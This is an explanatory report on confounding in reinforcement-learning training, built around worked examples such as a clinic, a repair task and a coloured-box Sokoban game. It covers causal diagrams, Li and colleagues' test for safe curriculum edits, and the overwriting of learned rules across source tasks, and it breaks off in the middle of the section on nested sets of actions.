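# Confounding in reinforcement-learning environments

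## Tasks, hidden variables and what confounding means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Confounding is an older idea from statistics. It occurs when two quantities are correlated because a third quantity, missing from the data, causes both. For example, people who carry a lighter develop lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smoking leads to both.

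Confounding can arise in reinforcement learning when an agent trains on something other than the task it will finally face, such as an easier version, a set of generated levels, or records of someone else's decisions. Such training can change how what the agent observes relates to what earns reward. The agent may then learn a rule that works in training but fails in the final task.

### Agents and their training tasks

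Most of the theory starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, x, s′) that action x in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, x). It assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the current state and action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates an MDP with a stockroom, in which the state is whether the room is full or empty, the action is whether to order goods, and the reward is the day's profit. A policy π(x | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward i steps away is multiplied by γ^i, where γ is between 0 and 1.

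The agent often cannot observe the state. A robot may not know exactly where in a building it is, and a physician may prescribe a drug without knowing the patient's DNA. Such cases can be modeled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The state evolves as before, but the agent receives only observations that depend on it, and the policy must choose actions based on the whole history of observations and actions. Whether a variable is hidden depends on the agent. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a second physician may have the genetic information, and a robot with better sensors may read its position almost perfectly. From here on, "hidden variable" means any quantity that affects the environment and that the agent in question does not observe.

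The target task is the one on which the designer finally judges the agent. Training on it alone is often too slow. Thirty on-off variables already make more than a billion states, and a beginner that moves at random may never reach the reward. The usual remedy is to train the agent on a sequence of tasks. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, trace this approach back to 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues used a hand-picked sequence to prepare agents for a modified version of Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A source task is a training task made by changing some part of the target task, and a curriculum is an ordered sequence of source tasks. In many current methods, an algorithm called the teacher picks or generates tasks to suit the agent's present skill. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty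 for Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit such adaptive curricula with producing agents that learn from less experience and cope better with unfamiliar settings. Where trial and error would be dangerous or unethical, as with patients, designers use recorded experience instead.

Li and colleagues define a source task as one that keeps the target task's actions, observations and reward function but changes how one or more variables are generated. Each such change is called an edit. The source task is aligned if the best decision rules for the actions concerned are also the best ones in the target task, and misaligned otherwise. Whether an edit preserves alignment depends on the causal relations among the variables, so judging it requires a way to represent those relations.

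### A clinic as a causal model

A structural causal model describes an environment as a set of variables, with a function for each that produces its value from other variables and from noise. It has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; the functions; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Bareinboim and colleagues use a clinic in which physicians choose between two treatments for a chronic disease. With one addition it looks like this:

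- Z, the patient's age, rescaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1
- X, the treatment: X = 1 if Z < 0.8, otherwise X = 0
- W, a side effect: W = X
- Y, recovery: Y = 1 if Z < 0.4 − 0.1·W, otherwise Y = 0

The rules for treatment and recovery come from the paper, with a free constant set to 0.1. This report adds the side effect W, which does not change the paper's numbers and gives the clinic the same structure as a four-variable model that the paper discusses separately.

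The causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect, which here gives two paths, X ← Z → Y and X → W → Y. Each missing arrow is an assumption. Leaving out a direct arrow from X to Y, for example, assumes that the treatment affects recovery only through the side effect. If age (Z) is missing from the data, the convention is to remove Z and draw a two-headed arrow between X and Y. This arrow marks an unobserved confounder, a hidden variable that causes both.

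The intervention do(x) sets X to the value x by replacing the physicians' rule for X with that constant and leaving every other function in the model unchanged. This removes the arrow from age to treatment. Similarly, do(π) replaces the physicians' rule with the agent's policy, π.

Treatment 0 is the better choice. If physicians gave every patient the same treatment, 40% would recover with treatment 0 and 30% with treatment 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.3. In the records, however, nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0, while P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Treatment 0 looks useless in the records only because physicians gave it to the oldest fifth of patients, whom neither treatment can help.

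da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference as two averages over a hidden variable u, for an agent in state s considering action a:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

Both lines average the same reward term, but with different weights. The first weights each age by how common it is among patients who got the treatment, and the second by how common it is among all patients.

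For larger diagrams, a mechanical test called d-separation shows when one variable can carry information about another. The test examines every path between the two, including paths that run against the arrows. A path is blocked if it passes through a variable whose value is known and at least one of the path's arrows points out of that variable. It is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known. If all paths are blocked, the two variables are independent, given what is known, in every model with that diagram.

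In the clinic example, two paths connect treatment (X) and recovery (Y), one through age (Z) and one through the side effect (W). Both are open when neither Z nor W is known. Knowing Z closes the path through age and leaves the path through the side effect, which carries the causal influence we want to measure. If W is also known, both paths are closed, and knowing the treatment doesn't help predict recovery any further.

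The rule about collisions is the least intuitive part. Suppose treatment 1 caused the side effect in only half of the patients who took it. Side effect and age are unrelated among all those patients, but they are related among the ones who failed to recover, because a patient without the side effect must be older than 0.4, while a patient with it need only be older than 0.3. The arrows from age and side effect collide at recovery, and knowing whether a patient recovered opens a path between these two otherwise unrelated variables.

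### Hidden variables and the best action

Write h for everything the agent has observed and done so far, and u for a hidden variable. The expected reward of action a is then

Σ_u P(u | h) · E[reward | h, u, a]

and by Bayes' rule P(u | h) is proportional to P(u) · P(h | u): how common each hidden value is, times how likely that value makes the agent's observations. Jiang and colleagues break up the value of a whole policy in the same way. The formula leaves room for an awkward possibility. The mechanics of reward, the second factor in the sum, can be exactly the same in training and in the target task, and the best action can still differ, because the weights P(u | h) differ. So anything that shifts the probability of the hidden variable given the observations can change what the agent ought to do.

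In a made-up repair example, 30% of the machines in the target task have a hidden fault. A warning light comes on in 80% of faulty machines and 20% of sound ones. Replacing a part earns a reward of 1 if the machine is faulty and −1 if it is sound, and leaving the part alone earns 0. The agent should therefore replace the part whenever the probability of a fault is above one half.

With good intentions, a designer might simplify the source tasks by wiring the light permanently on, or a teacher might notice that faulty machines are more instructive and raise their share to 90%.

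| Training condition | Chance of a fault, light on | Chance of a fault, light off | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | 63% | 10% | Replace only if the light is on |
| Light wired on | 30% | never occurs | Leave the machine alone |
| 90% of machines faulty | 97% | 69% | Always replace |

Neither scheme changes the rule that links faults to rewards. But in the target task, the correct policy earns an average of 0.10 per machine, while an agent that never replaces anything earns 0 and one that always replaces loses 0.40. Those last two agents would each have performed optimally in their own training.

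### Four routes to a wrong rule

The failure, or a close relative of it, can come about in at least four ways.

1. A designer edits a proxy, meaning an observed variable that carries information about a hidden one without causing the reward itself, like the warning light or the colour of the box in the Sokoban puzzle that Li and colleagues adapted. Once the designer sets its value by hand, it no longer tracks the hidden variable, and the agent learns a response to it that is wrong wherever it still does.
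2. A teacher selects tasks by how much the agent can learn from them, and hidden settings turn up more or less often than in the target task. A car that has practised on too many icy roads, in Jiang and colleagues' example, drives slowly in fair weather.
3. A generator produces tasks in which some incidental feature always accompanies the reward, as in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin stands at the far end of every ordinary training level. Heading for the far end and heading for the coin then earn the same, and the agent may learn either.
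4. The agent learns from data recorded by an actor who knew more than it does, such as da Costa Cunha and colleagues' doctor, who senses which patients are gravely ill and treats those aggressively. The records link aggressive treatment with bad outcomes even if the treatment helps, and the agent holds the action responsible for what the illness did.

In the formula, editing a proxy changes P(h | u), and selecting tasks changes P(u). Recorded data reflect the actor's knowledge, so the action becomes evidence about u. CoinRun differs from these cases because nothing in it has to be hidden. Even an agent that sees the coin and the end of the level perfectly has no experience that favours the rule "go to the coin" over "go to the end of the level".

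### Confounding in the strict and the loose sense

Strictly, confounding requires a hidden common cause. In the doctor's case, the severity of the illness affects both treatment and outcome. In the repair task, the fault affects both the light and the reward. The practical consequences depend heavily on which variables the hidden cause affects. When it affects both a recorded action and the reward, the records are misleading from the start. An observation that shares a hidden cause with the reward is useful, and an agent trained only in the target task would use the light correctly for this reason. The relation between observation and reward becomes harmful only when somebody changes one of the two for training.

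Researchers also use "confounding" more loosely, for any correlation that arises from how people made or collected the tasks. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level because the level generator was written to put it there, not because a hidden variable determines both positions. Someone could change the generator to put the coin elsewhere. Such a spurious correlation, in which neither variable causes the other, lasts only as long as the procedure that produced it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to treat blue sky as a sign of safety.

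Selection can also produce loose confounding, by the collision rule. Suppose a teacher keeps only difficult driving levels, and a level is difficult only if it is icy or dark. Every daytime level it keeps must then be icy, so ice and daylight are correlated in training even if they are independent in the target task.

The icy-road failure can occur without this kind of correlation. It is enough for a single hidden setting to appear more or less often in training than in use. Jiang and colleagues therefore call it a covariate shift, the usual term for a mismatch between training inputs and those encountered in use. It belongs with the other failures because it also arises through P(u | h).

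Partial observability and confounding are also easy to confuse. According to da Costa Cunha and colleagues, an agent in a POMDP lacks information about the state, but there is no ambiguity about what its actions cause, whereas a hidden confounder creates misleading associations between actions and outcomes. This distinction is correct as long as whoever chose the actions saw no more than the learner does. If an actor that sees the full state plays the same POMDP, and its logged moves are given to an agent with a partial view, the log is confounded data. The environment hasn't changed, so it seems better to treat this kind of confounding as a property of an environment together with a way of collecting experience from it.

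#### Noise and visible shifts

Plain noise differs from confounding in either sense. Bareinboim and colleagues draw the distinction with a condition called "no unmeasured confounder". It requires that every variable in the model that influenced a recorded action appear in the history available to the learner, and that whatever else influenced the action be independent of the noise behind all the other variables. A technician who replaces parts on the toss of a coin satisfies the condition, as does one who relies on the light but sometimes misreads it for reasons unrelated to the machine. Such noise slows learning, but more data makes up for it. A technician who acts on the sound of grinding bearings violates the condition if the log doesn't record that sound.

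More data of the same kind does not correct for confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment in the class of MDPs they study, where hidden factors may influence both actions and outcomes, there is another with the same recorded transitions and average rewards but different results under intervention. In their stockroom example, the average recorded profit is 0.1 on days when the manager leaves an empty room empty, but an agent that intervenes to leave it empty averages 0.82. The difference arises because a hidden daily factor affects both the manager's order and the profit, and the manager leaves the room empty only on the one day in ten when doing so is rarely profitable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy earns a total of 8.2, compared with 1 for the manager. The Markov property holds both in the records and under intervention, so checking for it would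 not have revealed the problem.

A shift in a variable that the agent fully observes is harmless for another reason. If the history h leaves only one possible value of the setting, P(u | h) is 1 for that value, however rare or common the teacher made it. In the repair task, the share of faults in training would be irrelevant if a light came on in every faulty machine and in no sound one. Jiang and colleagues derive the general result, provided that the curriculum includes every setting that can occur in the target task. An agent that never encountered ice in training therefore has no guarantee of acting well on it, even if the ice is plainly visible. The result also applies only to the best possible policy. An agent with limited training time may still do badly in visible conditions that it seldom practised, but more practice fixes this.

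#### What acting for oneself does and does not fix

An agent that makes its own choices in the target task avoids the bias in recorded data. Its action depends only on what it has observed, and perhaps on a random draw of its own, so the action gives no further information about the hidden variable u. If s is everything the agent based its choice on, then P(u | s, a) equals P(u | s), and the two averages that differed in the clinic are equal. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for every policy π, the environment that results from replacing the old actor's rule with do(π) satisfies the condition of no unmeasured confounder.

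They connect the point with the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in the 1920s wanted to know how pesticides affected crop yields. Farmers tended to use pesticides on their best land, which would have yielded more anyway. Fisher assigned the treatment to plots at random, so that soil quality could no longer influence which plots received it.

The guarantee covers only the environment in which the agent acts, so it doesn't protect against edited proxies, skewed selection or incidental features. With the light wired on, the repair agent chooses every action itself and correctly finds that replacing parts loses 0.40 per machine on average. This holds in the source tasks but not for lit machines in the target task. Likewise, the car trained on a surplus of ice and the agent in CoinRun can each measure the effects of their own actions in training without bias and still learn a rule that is wrong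 for the target task.

Further practice in the target task can correct the rule if the agent still tries the actions it has learned to avoid. If it leaves every lit machine alone, it receives 0 each time, as its training led it to expect.

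## Editing a variable that carries hidden information

Li and colleagues studied edits to proxies like the warning light in the repair example. They used a small game whose rules they wrote, so they could work out exactly what an agent learns from such an edit. They also derived a test that a designer can apply to an edit before training.

### A box whose colour reveals the reward

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes across a grid onto marked goal squares. Li and colleagues' version has one box and one goal. A hidden variable U_i, drawn at random at each time step i, determines the box's colour C_i. The box is yellow when U_i = 0 and blue when U_i = 1, with P(U_i = 1) = 3/4. U_i also determines the agent's reward for pushing the box into the goal, which is 10 if U_i = 0 and −10 if U_i = 1. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1.

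The reward depends on U_i and not on the colour, so painting the box would not change the reward for pushing it. In the target task the agent can ignore this distinction, because the colour and the hidden variable always match. It should bring the box to the square next to the goal, wait until the box turns yellow, and push it in. The wait lasts three steps on average and reduces the total reward by 0.3, which is little compared with a reward of 10.

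Now suppose that a designer wants to spare a beginner the wait and fixes the colour to yellow. This looks sensible, since yellow is the colour at which the agent should push. But the hidden variable goes on varying as before, and the average reward for the final push becomes

E[Y | next to goal, do(C = yellow, X = push)] = 10·(1/4) − 10·(3/4) = −5

whereas in the target task it is

E[Y | next to goal, C = yellow, do(X = push)] = 10

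The agent therefore learns never to push the box in. If the push ends the game, this holds only when fewer than 50 steps remain, because each idle step reduces the reward by 0.1. In a demonstration by Li and colleagues, an agent trained with Currot, a standard curriculum generator, learned to avoid pushing the box.

The edit changes P(u | h), the probability of the hidden variable given what the agent has observed. The chance that a yellow box is worth pushing falls from 1 to 1/4. A better memory would not help the agent, because U_i takes a fresh value at each step and what happened earlier does not affect the next push. Li and colleagues used learning algorithms designed for agents that see the full state. Their justification is that the agent can determine the hidden variable from what it observes, both in the target task and in aligned source tasks. This is no longer true once a designer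 fixes the colour.

Li and colleagues work out only the case of 3/4, but the same arithmetic applies to other values. If q is the probability that U_i = 1, a push with the colour fixed earns 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q on average, whichever colour the designer picked.

| P(U = 1) | Average reward for a push, colour fixed | Lesson if fixed to yellow | Lesson if fixed to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | −5 | Don't push yellow boxes (wrong) | Don't push blue boxes (right) |
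| 1/2 | 0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1/4 | +5 | Push yellow boxes (right) | Push blue boxes (wrong) |

When U_i = 1 less than half the time, a source task with the colour fixed to blue teaches the agent to push blue boxes, and each such push loses 10 in the target task. This agent scores lower than one that never pushes, but further practice corrects its mistake more easily, because it gets the penalty as soon as it pushes a blue box. An agent that has learned not to push yellow boxes gets no such correction, like the repair agent that leaves every lit machine alone.

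The two correct lessons in the table are correct only because of the value of q, and one of them is nearly useless. With q = 3/4 and the colour fixed to blue, the agent correctly learns not to push a blue box into the goal, but it has no reason to bring the box up to the goal, because every other move carries the same penalty of 0.1. A designer who doesn't know how often U_i = 1 can't tell which edits will work, so a test that doesn't require this number would be useful.

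### Which variables a designer may edit

Li and colleagues describe a target task by a structural causal model of the environment, a reward function, and a policy space. The policy space lists the observations S_i that the agent may use to choose each action X_i. An edit may change the function that produces a variable or the distribution of its noise, but not the causal diagram. Δ is the set of edited variables. Fixing the box's colour throughout the game puts its colour at every step (C_1, C_2, and so on) in Δ. Moving the agent and the box to new starting squares puts only their locations at the first step, L_1 and B_1, in Δ.

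To represent an edit in the causal diagram, Li and colleagues add a node τ, called an edit indicator, with an arrow into each variable in Δ. It works like a switch that has one setting for the target task and another for the source task. The edit is harmless if the setting of the switch carries no information about future rewards beyond what the agent already has when it acts. Formally, Δ is editable with respect to a set of actions if, for every action X_i in that set,

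τ ⊥ Y ∩ De(X_i) | X_i, S_i

This is Definition 4 in the paper. The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, Y for the set of all rewards, and De(X_i) for everything downstream of the action. The variables after the bar, here the action and the observations it is based on, have known values. The designer checks the condition in the diagram with the agent's policy in place, where the only arrows into X_i come from S_i.

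The condition covers only rewards downstream of the action because earlier rewards don't matter to the choice. For example, a new starting square changes what the agent earns at step 1, but those earnings are already in the past when the agent chooses its action at step 2.

Li and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if Δ is editable with respect to an action X_i, the optimal rule for that action is the same in both tasks:

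π_i^tar(X_i | s_i) = π_i^src(X_i | s_i) for every s_i in Ω^tar ∩ Ω^src

Here π^tar and π^src are the optimal policies in the target and source tasks. Ω^tar is the set of observations the agent can encounter in the target task when it follows π^tar, and Ω^src is the corresponding set for the source task.

The best action is the one with the highest expected sum of later rewards. This expectation depends on how those rewards are distributed, given s_i and X_i, and on the rules that the agent will follow afterwards. If the switch is d-separated from the rewards, their distribution is the same in both of its settings. The proof handles the agent's later rules by induction, starting with an action whose best choice doesn't depend on how the agent will choose any other, typically the last one in the game, and working backwards. Two actions count as a single joint action if each affects how best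 to choose the other. The proof requires that the total reward is a sum of the individual rewards, and that no hidden variable influences the agent's actions except through its observations. The second requirement is met if the agent makes its own choices.

The equation applies only to observations that both tasks share. If the box always starts next to the goal in a source task, the agent can learn the final push there, but not how to steer a box around a corner. If the two tasks share no observations, the equation holds trivially, and the source task is aligned but useless. The theorem also compares only optimal policies, so an agent that leaves an aligned source task half-trained may still carry over a bad rule.

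### Starting positions and colour

In the diagram of the Sokoban game, the action X_i and the box's location B_i affect the current reward Y_i. Together with the agent's location L_i, they also determine where the agent and the box will be at the next step. A two-headed arrow joins the colour C_i to Y_i because U_i causes both. The agent chooses X_i after observing L_i, B_i and C_i.

Suppose first that the designer changes only the starting locations, L_1 and B_1. The agent observes both when it chooses its first action. Every path from the switch to a reward goes through one of them and leaves it by an outgoing arrow, so observing them blocks every path. At the second action, the agent observes L_2 and B_2 instead. The starting locations can influence later rewards only through these two variables, so observing them blocks the paths again. The same holds at every later step.

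The collision rule requires one more check. Arrows from L_1 and X_1 both point into L_2, so knowing L_2 opens a path back through the first action to C_1, then U_1, then Y_1. But Y_1 isn't downstream of the second action, and U_1 influences nothing after the first step, so this path never reaches a reward that the agent can still affect. The starting locations are therefore editable with respect to all actions.

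The colour fails the test because of a much shorter path, τ → C_i ← U_i → Y_i. This path is open because two arrows meet at C_i and the agent knows C_i. Pushing a yellow box earns 10 if the designer didn't paint it, but −5 on average if the designer did, so someone who sees a yellow box needs to know whether it was painted to predict the reward. If the agent were colour-blind, the path would be blocked at C_i and the designer could paint the box at will.

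The conclusion would also be different if the colour itself caused the reward, for instance because a judge rewarded the agent for pushing yellow boxes. The path would then be τ → C_i → Y_i, and knowing C_i would block it. The designer could fix the colour to yellow, and the agent would earn the full 10 for each push in training. But in the target task, pushing a yellow box earns 10 and pushing a blue one loses 10 in both games, so no amount of experience in that task alone would show whether it is safe to fix the colour.

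### Finding all the safe edits

A designer usually wants to know everything that is safe to change, because more freedom makes it easier to simplify the task. Li and colleagues give a procedure for finding this, FINDMAXEDIT. Its inputs are the causal diagram, with the agent's policy in place, and the set of actions for which the optimal rules should carry over.

1. Start with an empty set of editable variables.
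2. Take any variable that is neither an action nor a reward, add it to the set, and attach a switch to it.
3. For each action on the list, check whether the switch is d-separated from the rewards downstream of that action, given the action and its observations.
4. If the check fails for any action, remove the variable and skip the remaining checks. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no variables are left.

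In a Sokoban game of only two steps, the checks come out as follows.

| Edited variable | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting locations, L_1 and B_1 | passes | passes |
| First colour, C_1 | fails | passes |
| Second locations, L_2 and B_2 | fails | passes |
| Second colour, C_2 | fails | fails |

The designer may edit only the starting locations if the rules for both actions must carry over, but may edit everything except C_2 if only the rule for the second action must. The second locations can't be edited when the first action's rule must carry over, because changing how they come about changes what that action leads to. The first colour can be edited when only the second action's rule must carry over, because U_1, the hidden variable behind that colour, has no influence after the first step.

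The order in which the procedure tests the variables doesn't matter, because Li and colleagues prove that there is only one maximal editable set (Theorem 2). Each variable passes or fails the test regardless of which others are in the set, so the maximal set consists of all the variables that pass. Every subset of it is also editable, so the designer can combine the permitted edits freely within a source task.

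FINDMAXEDIT takes little compute. For a diagram with n nodes and m arrows, one d-separation check takes O(n + m) time. Li and colleagues say that FINDMAXEDIT takes O(d(n + m)) time with d actions, but their appendix gives this figure only for checking a set that the designer has already chosen, and O(dn²) for finding the maximal set. The appendix seems closer to the procedure as written, which may run d checks for each of n variables. Attaching switches to all the variables at once and searching the diagram once per action would reduce the time to O(d(n + m)). The difference hardly matters in practice, because a diagram that people can draw by hand is small enough for either.

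### Limits of the test

An edit that passes the test gives an aligned source task, but an edit that fails may also be harmless. Editing the colour fails for every value of P(U = 1), because the test uses only the diagram, which contains no probabilities. But if U_i = 1 only a quarter of the time, fixing the colour to yellow teaches the agent to push yellow boxes, which is correct.

The designer can safely produce more yellow boxes in the original game by changing the hidden variable instead of the paint. If the designer sets U_i = 0 at every step, the box is always yellow, every push into the goal earns 10, and the agent learns the right rule for yellow boxes. This edit also fails the test, because U_i affects the reward directly.

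The test is so strict because d-separation keeps the entire distribution of later rewards the same in the two tasks. Alignment needs much less, since it requires only that the best action remain best. Li and colleagues relate their work to transportability, which asks whether we can compute a causal effect in one environment from what we learned in another. Since they want only the best action to carry over and not the size of its effect, a weaker condition might be enough, but it would probably have to use numbers as well as the diagram.

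The strictness is a small problem in Sokoban, because the designer can simplify the game by moving the box closer to the goal. It would be a bigger problem in a task where the designer can change only a proxy.

The test also doesn't measure how much the agent loses from a misaligned source task. Suppose the colour is a noisy signal that matches the hidden variable U_i with probability r, whichever value U_i takes, and P(U_i = 1) is still 3/4. With the colour fixed to yellow, a push still earns −5 on average, so the agent still learns not to push. How much it loses by following that rule in the target task depends on r. Pushing a yellow box there earns 10 on average if r = 1, 5 if r = 0.9, and about 1.4 if r = 0.8. At r = 0.7 a push loses 1.25 on average, so never pushing is the right rule in the target task too. The diagram is the same in all of these cases, so the test gives the same result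 and can't help a designer choose between a slightly misaligned source task and no curriculum at all.

Everything above also assumes that the diagram is correct. Li and colleagues take it as given and leave learning it from data to others. If a designer mistakenly draws an arrow from the colour to the reward instead of the two-headed one, the colour passes the test, and the agent then trains on a push that loses 5. Bareinboim and colleagues note that most of the literature assumes that the agent's knowledge matches the environment.

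A missing arrow in the diagram is more dangerous than a superfluous one because it can let a harmful edit through. A superfluous arrow can only add paths, so at worst it rules out a harmless edit. A designer who is unsure whether two variables share a hidden cause should therefore draw the two-headed arrow, even though fewer edits will pass.

The diagram is easier to draw when the target task is a program, such as Sokoban, because the designer can read the arrows off the source code. For a robot in a real building, or for a clinic, there is no such code, so the diagram is a set of claims about the world that may be wrong.

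### Choosing source tasks by similarity

Before Li and colleagues' work, the usual protection against harmful source tasks was to choose ones that resemble the target task. They cite methods by Svetlik and colleagues (2017) and by Silva and Costa (2018), which judge resemblance by rules of thumb that draw on knowledge of the domain. Currot, which Klink and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a mathematical distance instead. It describes each task by a list of settings, such as where the box starts, and picks a probability distribution over tasks for the next round of training. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out its rule. Choose the distribution p that minimises

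W₂(p, μ)

where μ is the target distribution of tasks, subject to two constraints:

- the agent's expected return is at least δ on every task to which p gives any probability
- W₂(p, q) ≤ ε, where q is the distribution from the previous round

W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions were piles of sand, it would measure how far one has to carry the sand to turn one pile into the other, with longer distances counting extra. The agent thus trains on tasks it can already manage, and these move towards the target in small steps. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of curriculum methods that move probability from easier tasks towards the target in this way. The weakness it identifies in these and other automated methods is the amount of computation they need.

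Confounding exposes a separate weakness in distance measures that use only a task's settings. A source task that fixes the colour to yellow differs from the target in one setting, whereas an aligned source task that changes where the agent and the box start differs in several. Most natural distance measures therefore rate the first task as more similar to the target, even though it is the harmful one. If the colour caused the reward and fixing it were harmless, the list of settings and the distance would be the same, so such measures cannot separate the safe edit from the harmful one.

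Currot's minimum return doesn't seem to have protected against misaligned source tasks in practice, though it might be expected to, since an agent can't earn much once the colour is fixed. In the Sokoban game, Li and colleagues found that 68% of Currot's source tasks were misaligned, compared with 66% to 69% for the three other generators. If a generator chose at random between leaving the colour alone, fixing it to yellow and fixing it to blue, about 67% of its tasks would be misaligned.

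A designer can use similarity and the causal test together. Li and colleagues remove the variables that fail the test from the settings a generator may vary, and leave the generator otherwise unchanged. With this filter, the agents learned to push the yellow box. The generator still has to set how far from the goal the box starts, but that is a matter of difficulty, which can't be determined from the causal diagram.

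Cho and colleagues consider it more principled to compare tasks by their causal models than by the agent's performance, but they object that designers rarely know the true causal structure. They instead estimate the differences between tasks from the agent's experience. Their method assumes a deterministic environment without hidden variables, so it does not cover the coloured box.

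## Ordering source tasks without losing what was learned

The test for edits applies to one source task at a time and covers only the actions on the designer's list. Over a curriculum, the agent carries a single policy from each source task to the next. While it learns the right rule for one action, it may replace an already correct rule for another. Li and colleagues call this policy overwriting and illustrate it with a two-step game.

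### Two source tasks that undo each other

Apart from the rewards, every variable in the game is either 0 or 1. A round of the target task goes as follows.

1. H takes the value 1 in 10% of rounds. The agent sees H, chooses its first action X_1, and earns 0.5 if X_1 differs from H.
2. A gate, Z, opens (Z = 1) in half of all rounds, whatever the agent did.
3. The agent sees the gate but no longer sees or remembers H. It chooses its second action X_2, and earns 1 if the gate is open and X_2 equals H.

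In symbols, with U_Z as a fair coin,

Z = ¬X_1 ⊕ U_Z

Y_1 = 0.5·(H ⊕ X_1)

Y_2 = (¬H ⊕ X_2) ∧ Z

where ¬ swaps 0 and 1, ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and ∧ gives 1 if both inputs are 1. Li and colleagues print the last formula without brackets, but their results require them to be here.

The best policy in the target task is to choose the opposite of H first and then 0. The first action always earns 0.5. The second is in effect a guess at H. Guessing 0 is right 90% of the time but is rewarded only when the gate is open, so it earns 0.45 on average, which brings the total to 0.95.

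The first source task raises the share of rounds with H = 1 from 10% to 90%. The opposite of H is still the best first action, but the best guess is now 1. The second source task leaves H unchanged and removes the coin, so the gate opens exactly when X_1 = 0. Since H is usually 0, the agent could usually earn 0.5 by choosing 1 first, but this would shut the gate and forfeit a likely reward of 1. It therefore always chooses 0 first and then guesses 0.

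| Training task | Rule for X_1 | Rule for X_2 | Reward in that task | Reward in target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task | Opposite of H | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First source task | Opposite of H (right) | 1 (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Second source task | Always 0 (wrong) | 0 (right) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

An agent that trains on the first source task and then on the second learns the right rule for X_2 but loses the one for X_1, and its reward in the target task falls from 0.55 to 0.50. In the reverse order it finishes with 0.55, and if the two tasks alternate it switches between the two policies. Training on an even mixture of the tasks doesn't help either, because the best policy for the mixture is the one from the first source task. That policy averages 0.775 on the mixture but earns only 0.55 in the target task.

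This differs from ordinary forgetting, in which a neural network can lose a skill because it is no longer trained on it. Here the agent keeps choosing X_1 but drops the right rule because that rule earns less reward in the new task, so more training would only reinforce the change.

The calculation assumes that the agent finds the best policy in every source task, but an agent that improves in small steps may not. If it starts the second source task with the policy from the first, it earns 0.6, and changing either rule alone reduces this. It could then get stuck, keeping the right rule for X_1 but never learning the one for X_2.

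### The example fails its own test

Li and colleagues describe H as editable with respect to X_1, and Z as editable with respect to X_2. Their claim about H is correct, but the one about Z seems to be a mistake. When the agent chooses X_2 it knows Z, but not X_1 or H, which leaves this path from the edit indicator to the reward open:

τ → Z ← X_1 ← H → Y_2

The arrows meet at Z, and knowing Z opens the path.

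If the agent keeps the right rule for X_1 during the second source task, the gate opens only when H = 1. An agent that sees an open gate should then guess 1, which is wrong in the target task. The agent therefore learns the right rule for X_2 in the second source task only because it also learns the wrong rule for X_1 there.

An obvious remedy is to freeze each rule once the agent has learned it, but this works only if the source tasks come in the right order. If the designer freezes the rule for X_1 after the first source task, the second one again teaches the agent to guess 1, and the reward in the target task stays at 0.55. In the reverse order, the agent learns to guess 0 in the second source task, keeps that rule, and then learns to choose the opposite of H in the first. Its reward in the target task is then the full 0.95.

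Giving the agent a memory fixes the example. The agent then knows H and X_1 as well as Z when it chooses X_2, so it no longer has to guess H, and the best policy in the target task earns 1.00. The memory also blocks the path above, so Z is now editable with respect to X_2, and H is editable with respect to both actions.

Overwriting still occurs in the repaired game. The first source task now teaches both rules correctly. The second still teaches the agent to open the gate by always choosing 0 first, and that policy earns 0.55 in the target task. An agent trained on the first source task and then the second therefore drops from 1.00 to 0.55, while one trained in the reverse order finishes at 1.00.

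The agent in the repaired game observes everything that matters, so overwriting can happen without confounding. It requires only that an edit be safe for one action and harmful for another. An appendix to the paper claims that all state variables are editable if the agent observes everything that directly affects the reward. That claim is false in this game, where the agent meets the condition but changing how the gate works still changes the best first action.

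### Nested sets of actions

Li and colleagues call a curriculum causally aligned if the agent never loses a correct rule on the way through it. Write π^(j) for the optimal policy in source task j, and π* for the optimal policy in the target task. Treating each policy as a set of decision rules, one per action, the definition requires for every j before the last that

(π^(j) ∩ π*) ⊆ (π^(j+1) ∩ π*)

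The definition requires every rule that source task j shares with the target task to reappear in the next source task. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a curriculum whose source tasks teach no correct rules trivially satisfies it. The definition also does not account for reward, so an agent may keep all its correct rules and still do worse in the target task for a while if its wrong rules change for the worse.

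Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition for target tasks that are soluble. In a soluble task, the agent can work out its best later action without knowing which rule it followed for earlier ones. To express this in the causal diagram, they add a node π_j with an arrow into each action X_j, which stands for the choice of rule for that action. The task is soluble if, for every earlier action X_j and later action X_i,

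Y ∩ De(X_i) ⊥ π_j | S_i, X_i

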